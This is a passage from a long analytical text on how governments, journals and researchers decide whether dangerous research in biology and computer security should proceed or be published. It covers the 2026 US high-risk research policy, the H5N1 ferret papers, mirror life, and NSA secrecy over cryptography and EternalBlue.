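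The researcher decides that her project may be research that the policy covers and attests to this in writing. Before submitting the proposal, she and the university's review committee write an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest, and the policy encourages universities to include local residents. A designated university official then certifies that the application is accurate.

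If the agency is interested, it asks for a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. The plan has to change the experiments so that they don't become dangerous research. In this case the laboratory might replace the live virus with particles that carry its outer protein but can't multiply. The plan can also include tighter cybersecurity, limits on laboratory access, and notice to a journal before the researchers submit a paper.

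The agency sends these documents to a new independent board that serves the whole government. The board makes a recommendation, and the agency makes the final decision. The board's members are to include specialists in microbiology, medicine, ethics, cybersecurity and law enforcement. It should make its recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable". The deadline is 30 days for urgent work in a declared health or agricultural emergency and for work critical to national security. The board must provide the names of its members and publish an annual report on its recommendations, which addresses part of the complaint about the 2017 panel.

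If the project goes ahead, the university's committee checks the plan at least once a year, and the agency must approve any changes. If an experiment unexpectedly gives the virus a dangerous new ability, the 24-hour reporting rule applies, as it does to unreviewed work, with the same five-year funding bar for violations.

Under the policy's definition, the risk plan is not a way to allow dangerous or potential research, yet the policy also lets potential research proceed under such a plan. Perhaps the drafters meant that the plan's changes should turn potential research into something safer before it begins. Agencies will have to clarify this, because it determines whether a researcher can carry out her original experiment with safeguards or must replace it.

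She could also have attested that the project raised no concern. Funding agencies check the attestations on proposals they are considering, and the board may audit a random sample of up to 25% of these negative attestations each year. Even at the maximum rate, a false attestation has a 75% chance of not being audited, and the chance that none of five separate false attestations is audited is 0.75^5, or about 24%. These figures are optimistic because the board may audit fewer attestations, and an auditor may miss the problem in a misleading proposal.

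Deterrence therefore depends largely on the penalties. Besides the five-year bar, grant terms must make compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay. The phrase comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from people who obtain federal money by lying. The law also lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf. A researcher's violation can count as the university's too, so universities have a strong reason to check attestations carefully, and perhaps to discourage borderline projects that would have passed review.

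### Work outside the ban

The policy exempts purely computational work, so federal money can still pay for a computer model that designs a new virus. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the virus. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, the White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet, rather than restrict such work.

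The exemption makes sense if the main concern is an accident, because a computational design can't infect anyone. It is harder to reconcile with the policy's own concern about information hazards, because the design may be the knowledge a reviewer would most want to keep from being created. But reviewing every model that might produce a harmful design would cover a lot of ordinary computational biology, including work on vaccines.

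The policy's requirements also depend on federal funding. A university that receives federal life-science funding must check all its life-science research against the definitions, including projects paid for by companies or charities. It must report dangerous or potentially dangerous work to its main federal funder every year. The policy strongly encourages the university to stop privately funded dangerous research but doesn't forbid it. A company with no federal funding doesn't even have to report such work, though ignoring the policy may count against it if it later applies for a federal grant or contract.

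Oversight of privately funded research can depend on a laboratory's goodwill. U.S. Right to Know describes a privately funded laboratory that told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that it planned to make a hybrid of two coronaviruses. GAO acknowledged that the government would not have known about the project if the laboratory had not reported it. Separate rules cover work with certain listed pathogens, regardless of who funds it. For everything else, the United States Government concedes that stopping all dangerous research will require new legislation, and it has asked a working group to study the options.

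### Deadlines and delays

The policy is dated 20 July 2026, but the White House released it on 28 July. It contains several deadlines, which people have counted in different ways.

| Step | Time allowed | Counted from 20 July | Counted from 28 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies set up the independent board | 90 days | 18 October 2026 | 26 October 2026 |
| Agencies issue guidance to research institutions | 120 days | 17 November 2026 | 25 November 2026 |
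| Departments issue guidance for their own missions, and institutions set up committees | 180 days | 16 January 2027 | 24 January 2027 |

CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the implementation date, which matches the 120-day deadline. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, counted the 90 and 120 days from the policy's release. In the policy itself, they run from its "issuance", which more naturally means 20 July. Neither article mentions that departments have 180 days for guidance specific to their missions. This separate deadline could mean there will be two documents, one for universities and one for the department, or it could be a drafting error. NIH has committed to 120 days.

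That date passed with no visible result. In late November 2026, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, recorded no NIH guidance on the policy and told institutions to keep watching for it. By then NIH had issued guidance on a different policy, for buying synthetic DNA. Research that NIH flagged in 2025 as potentially dangerous was still paused about 18 months after the first suspension. The pause is due to end only when the guidance is out and the review system exists, so some researchers have waited well over a year for a review that should take 90 days.

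### Too vague, too strict or about right

Lipsitch, who had graded the 2024 rules highly, was much less sure about this policy. He told *Science*, in remarks that SEJ reproduces, that it could turn out to be anything "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gronvall thought it was intended to chill all research into infectious disease. Both had found something to like two years earlier, so a general dislike of regulation doesn't explain their reactions.

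Others object to the ban itself. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and better training instead of prohibiting research that might help detect or treat disease. Shahbaz Salehi, who runs infection control at a California hospital, argued in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that ending this funding weakens the main defence against new infections. Brenna Doran, an infection-control consultant, asked what gap another committee would fill and who would choose its members.

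Segal and Salehi may be right about some experiments, but they don't show how often work in the forbidden category has led to a vaccine or an earlier warning. Doran's question is easier to answer. Before 2026 reviewers depended heavily on lists of agents, and researchers could create a danger with an unlisted organism. Removing the lists closes that gap, but thousands of scientists then have to interpret vague phrases such as "substantial risk", and it is hard to get the wider coverage without the vagueness.

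The policy's defenders stress responsibility and trust. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that some research is too risky to pursue, that everyone in biomedicine must watch for risks, and that researchers, institutions and funders should be held accountable for failing to report them. Under NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the duty to weigh benefits and risks extends to "every experiment". Officials also expect a public-facing board to restore public confidence in the life sciences. That hope is reasonable, but the board will earn confidence only if it explains in its reports how it decides which research is too risky, and the policy lets it leave out anything that might compromise security.

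### Mirror life

A footnote in the policy counts creating mirror organisms as making a biological agent more harmful. No one has made such an organism. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and living things almost always use the same form of each. Proteins are made of left-handed building blocks, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

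In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against building a mirror bacterium, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. They published a technical report of about 300 pages alongside the article. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. The group thought that building one would take at least a decade and a great deal of money. They wanted researchers not to make mirror life, and funders not to pay for it, unless new evidence showed that it would be safe. Kate Adamala, one of the 38, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up.

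The warning was an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, because it drew attention to a possible catastrophe that few people had considered. The scientists could have approached the main funders privately, but a private agreement would have missed people the scientists didn't know. Several laboratories were already making mirror molecules openly, and any of their successors might have taken the last steps without knowing the danger. Potential attackers could do very little with the warning, because even the best laboratories lacked the ability to act on it. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, publication helped the people who could prevent the danger much more than it helped anyone who might want to cause it.

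The timing also made it easier for researchers to give up the goal of creating mirror bacteria, because in 2024 no company and hardly any careers depended on them. The same group might have found this harder in 2040 if several laboratories had already made mirror cells. The scientists also compared their evidence before they published, which is roughly what Bostrom and colleagues recommend to people who could each act alone.

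Critics questioned how certain the danger was and how far restrictions should reach. Mirror molecules could make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose group makes mirror-image enzymes, has insisted that this chemistry is distinct from creating a living organism. The 38 scientists also wanted to protect research on mirror molecules. The difficult case is a mirror-image version of the ribosome, the machinery that cells use to make proteins, because it would make mirror drugs easier to produce but also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell. A ban that covered only mirror cells would still let researchers build the ribosome. Extending the ban to the ribosome would sacrifice useful medicine to prevent something that may never happen.

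Scientists discussed mirror life at a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, and later that year in Paris and Manchester. The footnote in the American policy followed in July 2026, 19 months after the warning. It mentions mirror organisms but not mirror molecules, which is close to what the 38 scientists had asked for. Like the rest of the policy, it applies only to federal funding.

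### Ethics review in computing

Computer scientists also face review before some experiments, but their reviewers usually consider different questions than biologists' reviewers do. At American universities, ethics boards examine research on human subjects. Someone who looks for flaws in a program on their own laptop has no human subjects, so the board normally has nothing to examine. Under federal rules, these boards also should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge among a study's risks, while biologists are asked to assess those effects under the 2026 policy.

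The US Department of Homeland Security published the Menlo Report in 2012 to adapt research ethics to computing. Under its principles, researchers should respect people, weigh benefits against harms, treat people fairly, and respect the law and the public interest. It usually addresses problems like those that arose in 2009, when researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, took over the Torpig botnet, a network of infected computers controlled by criminals. For ten days they received the passwords and bank details the network stole. They had to decide how to protect the victims' data and whether to interfere with the infected computers, but there was little dispute about whether anyone should know how to take over a botnet.

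Researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed changes to the volunteers who maintain the Linux operating system, to see whether they would notice. The university's ethics board decided that this was not research on human subjects. The volunteers were furious at having been experimented on without their consent, and in 2021 a leading maintainer banned contributions from the whole university. The researchers withdrew their paper. Leading security conferences have since tightened their ethical checks, but these take place when authors submit a paper, after the work is done.

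Hacking laws also protect systems and their owners. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to get into someone else's computer without authorization, but since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. A researcher can usually avoid unauthorized access by buying a copy of the product and attacking that. Some countries go a little further. In Germany, it has been an offence since 2007 to produce hacking tools in preparation for a crime, but the offence depends on what the tool is for, and no official approves the research in advance.

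Prior review would be hard to enforce in computing. A virologist needs a laboratory, trained colleagues and usually a grant, all of which give an institution some control, but a security researcher can find many flaws with just a laptop. Stopping the search would also achieve less, since the flaw remains in the product whether or not an honest researcher looks for it.

Self-copying programs are closer to the biological case because the researcher creates something that could escape. In 1983 Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California, wrote one of the first experimental computer viruses and tested it on a shared university machine with careful safeguards. The virus gained full control of the system in less than an hour on average. After hearing the results, the administrators banned further security experiments on the machine. Cohen complained that the ban also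 stopped his plans to track viruses and strengthen passwords, which might have made the machine safer.

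## Deciding whether to publish dangerous biology

Banning experiments, as the administrators did after Cohen's virus, cannot undo results that already exist. In the autumn of 2011, when reviewers first asked whether two papers on H5N1 bird flu should be published, laboratories in Rotterdam and Wisconsin had already made the viruses the papers described, and the only decision left was who could read about them.

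### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 spreads easily among birds but rarely infects people, and nearly everyone who has caught it had been close to poultry. In 2011 nobody knew whether it could adapt to spread through the air between mammals. Two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, separately investigated whether it could. Each team made an altered virus that spread through the air between ferrets. Flu affects ferrets much as it affects people, so the results suggested, but could not prove, that H5N1 could start a human pandemic.

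Fouchier's virus was more worrying than Kawaoka's. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, Kawaoka's virus did not kill the ferrets, and existing vaccines and antiviral drugs worked against it. Fouchier's was closer to natural H5N1. It turned out to spread less well than seasonal flu and to cause milder illness, but at a conference in Malta in September 2011 he had said that it spread as efficiently as seasonal flu. According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), he also said there that someone had convinced him to do something "really, really stupid".

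Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), set up after the Fink report, to review both. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out that the board had no legal authority over publication. Under US policy, the government restricts basic research by classifying it, so unless officials classified the papers, they could only ask for the cuts.

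On 20 January 2012 the two teams and other flu researchers announced they would suspend this kind of work for 60 days while governments and scientists discussed it. The journals held the papers back. The research pause lasted a year.

### What each side argued

*Adaptations of Avian Flu Virus Are a Cause for Concern* (Berns, Casadevall and colleagues, 2012) gave the board's reasons. People who plan for pandemics need to know that H5N1 can adapt to mammals, but they can act on that knowledge without the method. The method would mostly help someone who wanted to make such a virus. The journals could therefore keep most of the benefit and avoid most of the risk by publishing the conclusion without the method. The board members considered the possible harm unusually large because 59% of people with confirmed infections had died. They called their recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences.

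Fouchier, Herfst and Osterhaus (2012), in *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission*, answered that many people did need the details. Laboratories that monitor bird flu could look for the dangerous genetic changes and call for tougher control of any outbreak where they found them. Companies could test their vaccines and drugs against the right strain. Some researchers might also be unknowingly working with viruses close to the dangerous form.

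Fouchier and his co-authors also complained that governments did not always act urgently to stamp out poultry outbreaks, partly because some experts had told them that H5N1 was unlikely to cause a pandemic. This resembles the old Bugtraq argument that publicity makes a slow company fix its product. The comparison is imperfect because the board was willing to have the alarming conclusion published, and that conclusion would have put most of the pressure on governments.

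Last, they argued that withholding the methods would achieve little, because they had used only published techniques and other virologists could do something similar. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, objects that a paper also gathers scattered information and explains it clearly, which can greatly reduce the time and skill a reader needs. The argument is also in tension with the claim that monitoring laboratories needed the paper. If any competent virologist could work out the details, those laboratories could too, although without the paper they would have had to repeat a dangerous experiment.

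Other opponents of the cuts appealed to scientific freedom. *Great Expectations*, an essay on the ethics of the case, replies that scientists already accept that they can't publish everything, such as the names of patients in a study. Scientists can also confirm a result without everyone seeing it, and each repetition of this experiment would have given the virus another chance to escape. The essay cites the Manhattan Project as proof that secret science can be reliable. That example is hard to apply to bird flu research, because the American government employed the bomb scientists and could control where they lived, whereas the people who track bird flu work for many governments.

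### No lawful way to share the details

The board's compromise depended on a confidential way to give the omitted details to people who needed them. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, the board's chair said it had never meant to keep the details from anyone with a legitimate need. In December 2011 the US government said it was working on secure access to them.

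Fouchier and his co-authors wanted the details to go to public health services in 16 countries and territories where H5N1 had recently infected people or animals, including China, Egypt, Indonesia and Iran. They also wanted to include international reference laboratories, vaccine and drug companies, and other research groups. Secrecy would give less protection as more people received the details, but a short list would have excluded places where a pandemic might begin.

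US export law made sharing harder still. Harris (2016) told a National Academies committee that information about certain dangerous agents normally needs an export licence. The results of "fundamental research" are exempt, but only if researchers publish them and share them broadly. Once a journal removes the details, the exemption may no longer cover them, and a scientist could need a licence to send them abroad or even to discuss them with a foreign colleague in the United States. Harris thought sharing was still possible because officials could grant licences, and she saw some merit in an orderly legal process. But licensing was a slow way to get the details to laboratories in 16 places during an outbreak.

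Withholding research results also threatened a 2011 international agreement, reached after years of negotiation, under which countries would share samples of flu viruses in return for some of the benefits of research on them. Countries that had supplied samples would have had good reason to resent an American decision to hide what scientists had learned from such viruses.

In February 2012, the World Health Organization convened 22 people, including the researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and cut versions of the papers under tight security, according to statements collected in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They concluded that publishing cut versions with restricted sharing was "not viable" because public health workers urgently needed the information. They preferred to publish the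 papers in full after a further delay for a safety review and an effort to explain the research to the public.

Competing companies kept Spectre and Meltdown secret for months, so a wide embargo is possible. But each company had a product to fix and knew the secrecy would end. Nobody had proposed a date or event that would release the H5N1 details, and the scheme would have had to keep them secret indefinitely. The WHO group thought a system for sharing sensitive results might be useful in future, and researchers eventually tried tiered access for a study of AI protein design.

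### The second vote

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised papers. It had new information on how H5N1 was evolving in nature and a classified security briefing. This time it unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications were made.

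NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out the disagreement over Fouchier's paper. The majority believed that the changes he described did not produce a virus that was both highly harmful and able to spread through the air between mammals, so the paper would not enable anyone to do harm in the near term. The minority concluded that his virus seemed as harmful as its natural parent. The 18 members therefore disagreed about the virus's properties as well as about how much risk to accept.

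They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected the data to improve monitoring and help officials choose which vaccines to stockpile. The minority replied that existing monitoring was too weak to catch a contagious flu strain before it spread, and that natural viruses might change in other ways, so a list of dangerous changes could even distract people. Later experience gives the minority some support. Such a list helps only if someone is collecting samples, and genetic evidence suggests that H5N1 had been spreading among American dairy cows for months before officials identified it in March 2024. However, *Pandemic risk stemming from the bovine H5N1 outbreak* argues that scientists can't assess the danger properly if they study only existing viruses, and that regulation and public hostility now discourage them from doing more.

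Both groups said there was a critical need for a system to share sensitive findings. Without one, the members had to choose between publishing information they still thought could be misused and withholding it from people who might use it well. Some of the 12 may well have preferred a third option.

On 20 April the director of NIH and the US health secretary accepted the new advice, according to The Scientist's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Govt*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May.

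### An export licence for a manuscript

Fouchier still needed permission from his own government. The American dispute had surprised Dutch officials, and according to a presentation published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2015), they saw an export licence as the only tool available. EU rules require a licence to send certain technology outside the union, including some information about making dangerous flu viruses. *Science* is an American journal, so submitting the paper was arguably an export.

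Fouchier first planned to publish without a licence. CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* reported that he could face up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000. He then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence on 27 April 2012. *Science* published the paper in June.

Erasmus took the government to court over the principle. Fouchier's lawyer argued that two exemptions applied, because the methods were already public and the work was basic research. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem rejected both arguments, deciding that making an airborne virus was a practical goal and that Fouchier's study went beyond known methods. The court also cited the journal's interest in the paper as a sign that the findings were new, and by that reasoning hardly any result worth publishing could count as already public.

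In mid-2015 an appeal court annulled the ruling on procedural grounds, because Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it, so he had suffered no damage and there was nothing to decide. This left open whether the government could demand a licence. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch specialist in the ethics of technology, told Arms Control Law that researchers assumed they still had to apply. He added that a paper in a Dutch journal might formally need no licence, although it would spread worldwide within minutes or days.

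In the United States, removing details from the paper could bring those details under export control, whereas the Dutch government applied export control to the complete paper. Enemark criticises the EU rules for allowing only full publication or a ban, and proposes a permit to send a complete paper to a list of named scientists. The government would also send the paper to every country in the treaty against biological weapons, so that nobody could suspect a secret weapons programme. This would make a leak much more likely and give the findings to any member government that might secretly want such a weapon.

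### Schneier's five points

In April 2012, the Royal Society in London held a meeting on the H5N1 research and asked Schneier to explain the realities of computer security. He told Scientific American, in *A Crypto Expert's View on Scary Bird Flu Data*, that the discussion made him realise his experience might help virologists. His resulting essay, *Securing Medical Research*, makes five points that we can test against later events.

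Schneier first argues that secrets are fragile because one that becomes public can't be made secret again. But the disputed H5N1 details stayed secret for four to six months, long enough for most software embargoes, even though journal reviewers, board members and the WHO group had read them. A bigger difficulty is that Schneier gives virologists good reasons to distrust secrecy but can't offer them what cryptographers use instead. Kerckhoffs's principle relies on a key that can be replaced, and the human body has no equivalent.

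His second warning is that leaving out technical details works badly, because someone who knows that a result is possible can reconstruct them. The H5N1 case supports him well. Two teams reached similar results at about the same time by different routes, and participants in the WHO meeting thought that knowledgeable scientists could work out the omitted details. The botulinum case supports him less, because a scientist can't deduce the genetic sequence of an unfamiliar toxin from the fact that it exists. Leaving out details may also stop amateurs even when it can't stop experts, and David Franz, a board member, said that amateurs and terrorists were his concern.

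Schneier also argues that technical difficulty offers only short-term protection, because a task that is impossible today will be a doctoral thesis in 20 years and a school science project 20 years after that. Virus synthesis has advanced. In 2002 researchers announced that they had built poliovirus from scratch, and in 2018 others reported doing the same with horsepox, whose genome is almost 30 times as long. But human capabilities improve more slowly than equipment. Enemark cites the work of Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who found that organisation and management strongly affect whether a weapons programme can use knowledge it has acquired, and that these are hard to transfer from one place to another. Short-term protection can still be useful if someone uses the time it provides, as software embargoes show.

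Schneier's fourth point is that even if nobody had written the H5N1 papers, the data would still have been on a networked computer, and a determined attacker can break into almost anything. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) likewise found that digital storage made such research more vulnerable to hacking, while policy concentrated on formal publication. In December 2020, hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency and took documents about a Covid-19 vaccine, some of which later appeared online. No theft of the H5N1 data is known, though a careful thief might leave no sign. The people most able to steal such data probably work for governments that could also repeat the research, so secrecy protects against amateurs better than Schneier's argument suggests.

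Finally, he predicts that national bans will fail. If *Science* or *Nature* had refused the papers, he writes, someone else would have published them. He recalls that when US intelligence officials tried to control cryptography research in the 1970s and 1980s, some of it moved to Europe and Asia. The Dutch case doesn't test his prediction, because the government allowed publication, but it does show that a threat of prison can change one scientist's plans. Virologists also depend more on money and laboratories than cryptographers do. American money paid for the Dutch research, so an American refusal to fund it would have had effects abroad. Journals are easier to get around, because the most optimistic journal can publish what the others refuse, just as the most optimistic research group decides under the unilateralist's curse.

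Schneier warned against taking the comparison with computer security too far, writing that a vulnerability in every copy of Windows is not as bad as one in every person. He asked whether researchers could work with vaccine developers so that a vaccine would be ready when the results were published. This would be the biological equivalent of coordinated disclosure, and he admitted it would be hard.

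Meeting Schneier's condition would be hard, mainly because no one has a duty to make the vaccine, and a company can't expect to sell much protection against a virus that exists only in two laboratories. Even with enormous funding, the first widely authorised Covid-19 vaccines came 11 months after the virus's sequence was published, and vaccinating most of the world took much longer. Kawaoka's paper came closest to meeting the condition, since existing vaccines and drugs worked against his virus, though there were nowhere near enough doses for everyone. It was also the paper that the board approved unanimously.

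### Four other findings

Four other disputes ended differently.

| Finding | What the authors withheld | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Mousepox that killed vaccinated mice (2001) | Nothing | Other researchers repeated the work to test treatments, and the Fink committee discussed it |
| The 1918 influenza virus (2005) | Nothing, but they added text on the benefits | Researchers found in 2010 that a modern vaccine protected mice against it |
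| A new botulinum toxin (2013) | The genetic sequence | Other laboratories found that an existing antitoxin worked |
| Horsepox made from scratch (2018) | Nothing | Critics warned that it could help someone recreate smallpox, and the sponsor worked on a vaccine |

The mousepox researchers, Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and colleagues in Australia, had been trying to make mice infertile for pest control. They had not expected to create a deadlier virus, and they hoped that publication would warn others. No one had a process for reviewing such a paper, so the researchers, their institutions and one journal decided whether to publish it.

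The American board existed by September 2005, when it received two papers on the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, one of them describing its reconstruction. The board recommended publication and asked the authors to say more about the benefits to public health. The papers appeared within weeks. Enemark recounts that an opinion article in *The New York Times* called the published genome "essentially the design of a weapon of mass destruction". Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, thought the genome could help prevent another pandemic.

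David Evans's team at the University of Alberta synthesised horsepox to develop a safer smallpox vaccine, with funding from a drug company. Horsepox doesn't threaten people, but it is related to smallpox, which officially survives in only two laboratories. At least two journals rejected the paper before *PLOS ONE* accepted it after a review by its committee on dual-use research. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits of the Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* defends publication by arguing that much of the information was already available and that the paper gave experienced scientists only general guidance. It also cites the export rules that would have applied to an unpublished result. The defence is less persuasive for the finding as a whole, because the main hazard was arguably the demonstration that someone could synthesise the virus, which no editing would have removed.

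No attack is known to have followed any of these publications, but four cases are too few to show that such publications are safe. If each had carried a 1% chance of leading to a catastrophe, the chance of seeing none would still be about 96%.

The botulinum case looks most like coordinated disclosure. The researchers intended to release the sequence once an antitoxin existed, so their plan, unlike the H5N1 proposal, specified when the withholding would end. But a software maker gets the details of a flaw immediately, while the laboratories that could test or develop a treatment for the toxin had to wait. It would have been better to give the strain and the sequence at once to a few laboratories to test antitoxins, and to set a date for reviewing the decision. That might have been practical for botulinum, because far fewer people needed the details than in the H5N1 case.

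### What journals do with such papers

Journal editors began to organise after the 2001 anthrax letters. When *Science* published the poliovirus work in 2002, a US congressman introduced a resolution accusing the journal of publishing a blueprint for terrorists. Editors feared that governments would start deciding what they could publish. In early 2003 a group of 32 called on their colleagues to set up ways to review security problems, as reported in The Scientist's *New standards for publication of sensitive research*. They asked journals to include enough detail for others to check a result, but to remove information that would endanger the public. They accepted that an editor might occasionally have to change or refuse a paper.

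The two requests conflict in the cases that matter, because the details that let other scientists check a result often also let someone misuse it. The statement left each editor to decide which request to follow.

Practice still varies by journal. Some publishers have a written policy. Palgrave's *Editorial Policies*, for example, include a section on papers whose contents someone could directly misapply to threaten public health. In a typical review, the authors or a referee flag a concern, the editor consults people with security expertise, and the journal then accepts the paper, requests changes or rejects it.

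Many journals had no such procedure when researchers last surveyed them in detail. Harris cites a 2011 survey of 127 editors who worked for about 292 life-science journals. Only 11 said their journal had a written policy on dual-use research, and only 11 had any experience reviewing a paper for biosecurity. Among journals without a policy, nine in ten had no plans to write one. Yet nearly three-quarters of the editors agreed they had a responsibility to consider biosecurity threats.

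Editors have seldom changed or refused papers on security grounds. Harris counted six manuscripts that the US government had sent to its advisory board in more than a decade, four of which were the 1918 and H5N1 papers. She knew of two more papers that journals had rejected because editors and authors couldn't agree on what to remove, and two on botulinum toxin that were published without the toxin's sequence.

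Harris took these numbers as evidence that truly dangerous papers are rare. But editors could also be failing to recognise dangerous papers, which is plausible when fewer than one in ten editors has ever done such a review. The count also omits papers that authors softened before submission or never wrote. Harris noted that everyone involved has some reason to overlook a problem, since researchers need publications, funders like to see their projects succeed, and editors value openness.

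In 2017 the National Academies' *Policies Governing Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences Are Fragmented* found that editors had no established way to get advice from US government experts about a worrying manuscript. The 2026 policy suggests stricter review but still lets editors decide whether to publish.

Journals also receive work late, when its authors may already have described it in a grant application, in emails and at conferences, as Fouchier did in Malta. If one journal rejects a paper, another can still publish it. One of the two rejected papers that Harris knew of described how smallpox might evade diagnostic tests, and its author published it elsewhere.

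## When computer security keeps findings secret

The US government tried to hold back computer science papers long before it asked *Science* and *Nature* to cut details from the bird flu papers. In the early 1970s most American experts on ciphers worked in secret for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Then academics began to publish research on ciphers. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford described public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key, and a year later three researchers at MIT found a practical method. The NSA reasonably worried that foreign governments could learn to build stronger ciphers from open journals, and that it would then be able to read fewer of their messages.

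In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a conference. He warned that presenting cryptographic work to an international audience without a licence might break arms export law. He didn't mention his employer, and the agency later denied having asked him to write. Stanford's lawyers thought the university could defend Hellman but perhaps not his students, so he presented two students' papers himself while they stood silently beside him, and the government prosecuted nobody.

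In 1978 officials imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications, one for a cipher device and one for a voice scrambler. They withdrew both orders within months, after the inventors complained publicly. The same year, Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that it was unconstitutional to use the arms-export rules to stop private scientists from sharing their own cryptographic ideas.

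The NSA then turned to persuasion. In 1981 a panel of academics, formed at its request, recommended that researchers voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication. Some did, and the agency asked for few changes. But a voluntary system can't stop someone who disagrees. In 1989 the agency asked Xerox to withhold a paper by Ralph Merkle, who had been one of the silent students in 1977. A reviewer passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

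By then the agency had little left to protect. Researchers abroad were publishing too, and banks needed good ciphers as much as armies did. This kind of secret was also hard to keep. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had worked out public-key cryptography between 1970 and 1974 and told nobody outside government, but academics rediscovered it within a few years. The US government continued to restrict exports of encryption products until about 2000.

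### Flaws that governments keep

Spies and police also look for software flaws, or buy them from brokers. An agency with a zero-day can use it against a target or report it so that the maker fixes it for everyone. Once a patch is out, the exploit soon stops working. The US government decides whether to use or report a flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which dates from about 2010. The White House published the current rules in 2017.

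An agency submits the flaw to a secretariat at the NSA, which alerts the other members within one working day. They have five working days to declare an interest. Specialists from the interested agencies then try to agree, and if they can't, a review board votes. The board includes the intelligence agencies, the military, and the departments of Commerce, Energy, Treasury and Homeland Security. Its members consider how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, what they could do with it, whether a patch would reach users, and how much intelligence the flaw could provide. If they decide to disclose it, the maker should hear within seven working days where possible. If they keep it secret, they reconsider the decision every year.

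Most of these questions also appear in Shevlane and Dafoe's framework. The exception is intelligence, a benefit that depends on secrecy and goes to the same government that makes the decision. Outsiders have few figures for judging the results. In 2015 the NSA said that it had historically reported 91% of the flaws that went through its review, but it did not say how long it had used them first. A one-page report to Congress covering 2023 counted 39 disclosed flaws, ten of which had come up for review in earlier years. It did not give the number of flaws that agencies kept secret.

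The process also has gaps. Agencies can promise a seller or a foreign partner not to disclose a flaw. In 2016 the FBI paid for a way into a dead attacker's iPhone without buying the technical details, and said it therefore had nothing to submit.

### EternalBlue

The NSA's best-known exploit, EternalBlue, used a flaw in the way Windows computers share files that let an attacker take over a machine across a network without anyone clicking on anything. Former officials told *The Washington Post* that the agency used it for more than five years and obtained exceptional intelligence, although some staff thought the flaw too dangerous to keep. It is not publicly known whether the review board ever considered it.

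If RAND's rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year applied to this flaw, the chance that somebody else would find it within five years was 1 − 0.943^5, or about 25%. That estimate leaves out theft, which is how the agency lost the secret. In August 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers began to release stolen NSA tools. The agency warned Microsoft, which issued a patch on 14 March 2017. The group published EternalBlue on 14 April, and on 12 May the WannaCry worm used it to spread around the world. The worm forced England's health service to cancel thousands of appointments.

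Victims therefore had 59 days to install the patch before the attack. The NSA's defenders can fairly say that slow patching caused much of the damage, and that an earlier report would have shown attackers where to look. But if the agency had told Microsoft in 2012, computers sold after that would have come with the fix, and the attackers of 2017 would not have received a finished exploit for a flaw that so many machines still had.

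Using an exploit can also reveal it. Like Swire's trespasser who survives the pit, a target can learn from the attack, and it can then use the exploit itself. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a group of hackers, widely linked to China, had used versions of NSA tools at least a year before the leak. Symantec thought the hackers had probably copied the tools from an attack they had observed.

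### Export rules for hacking tools

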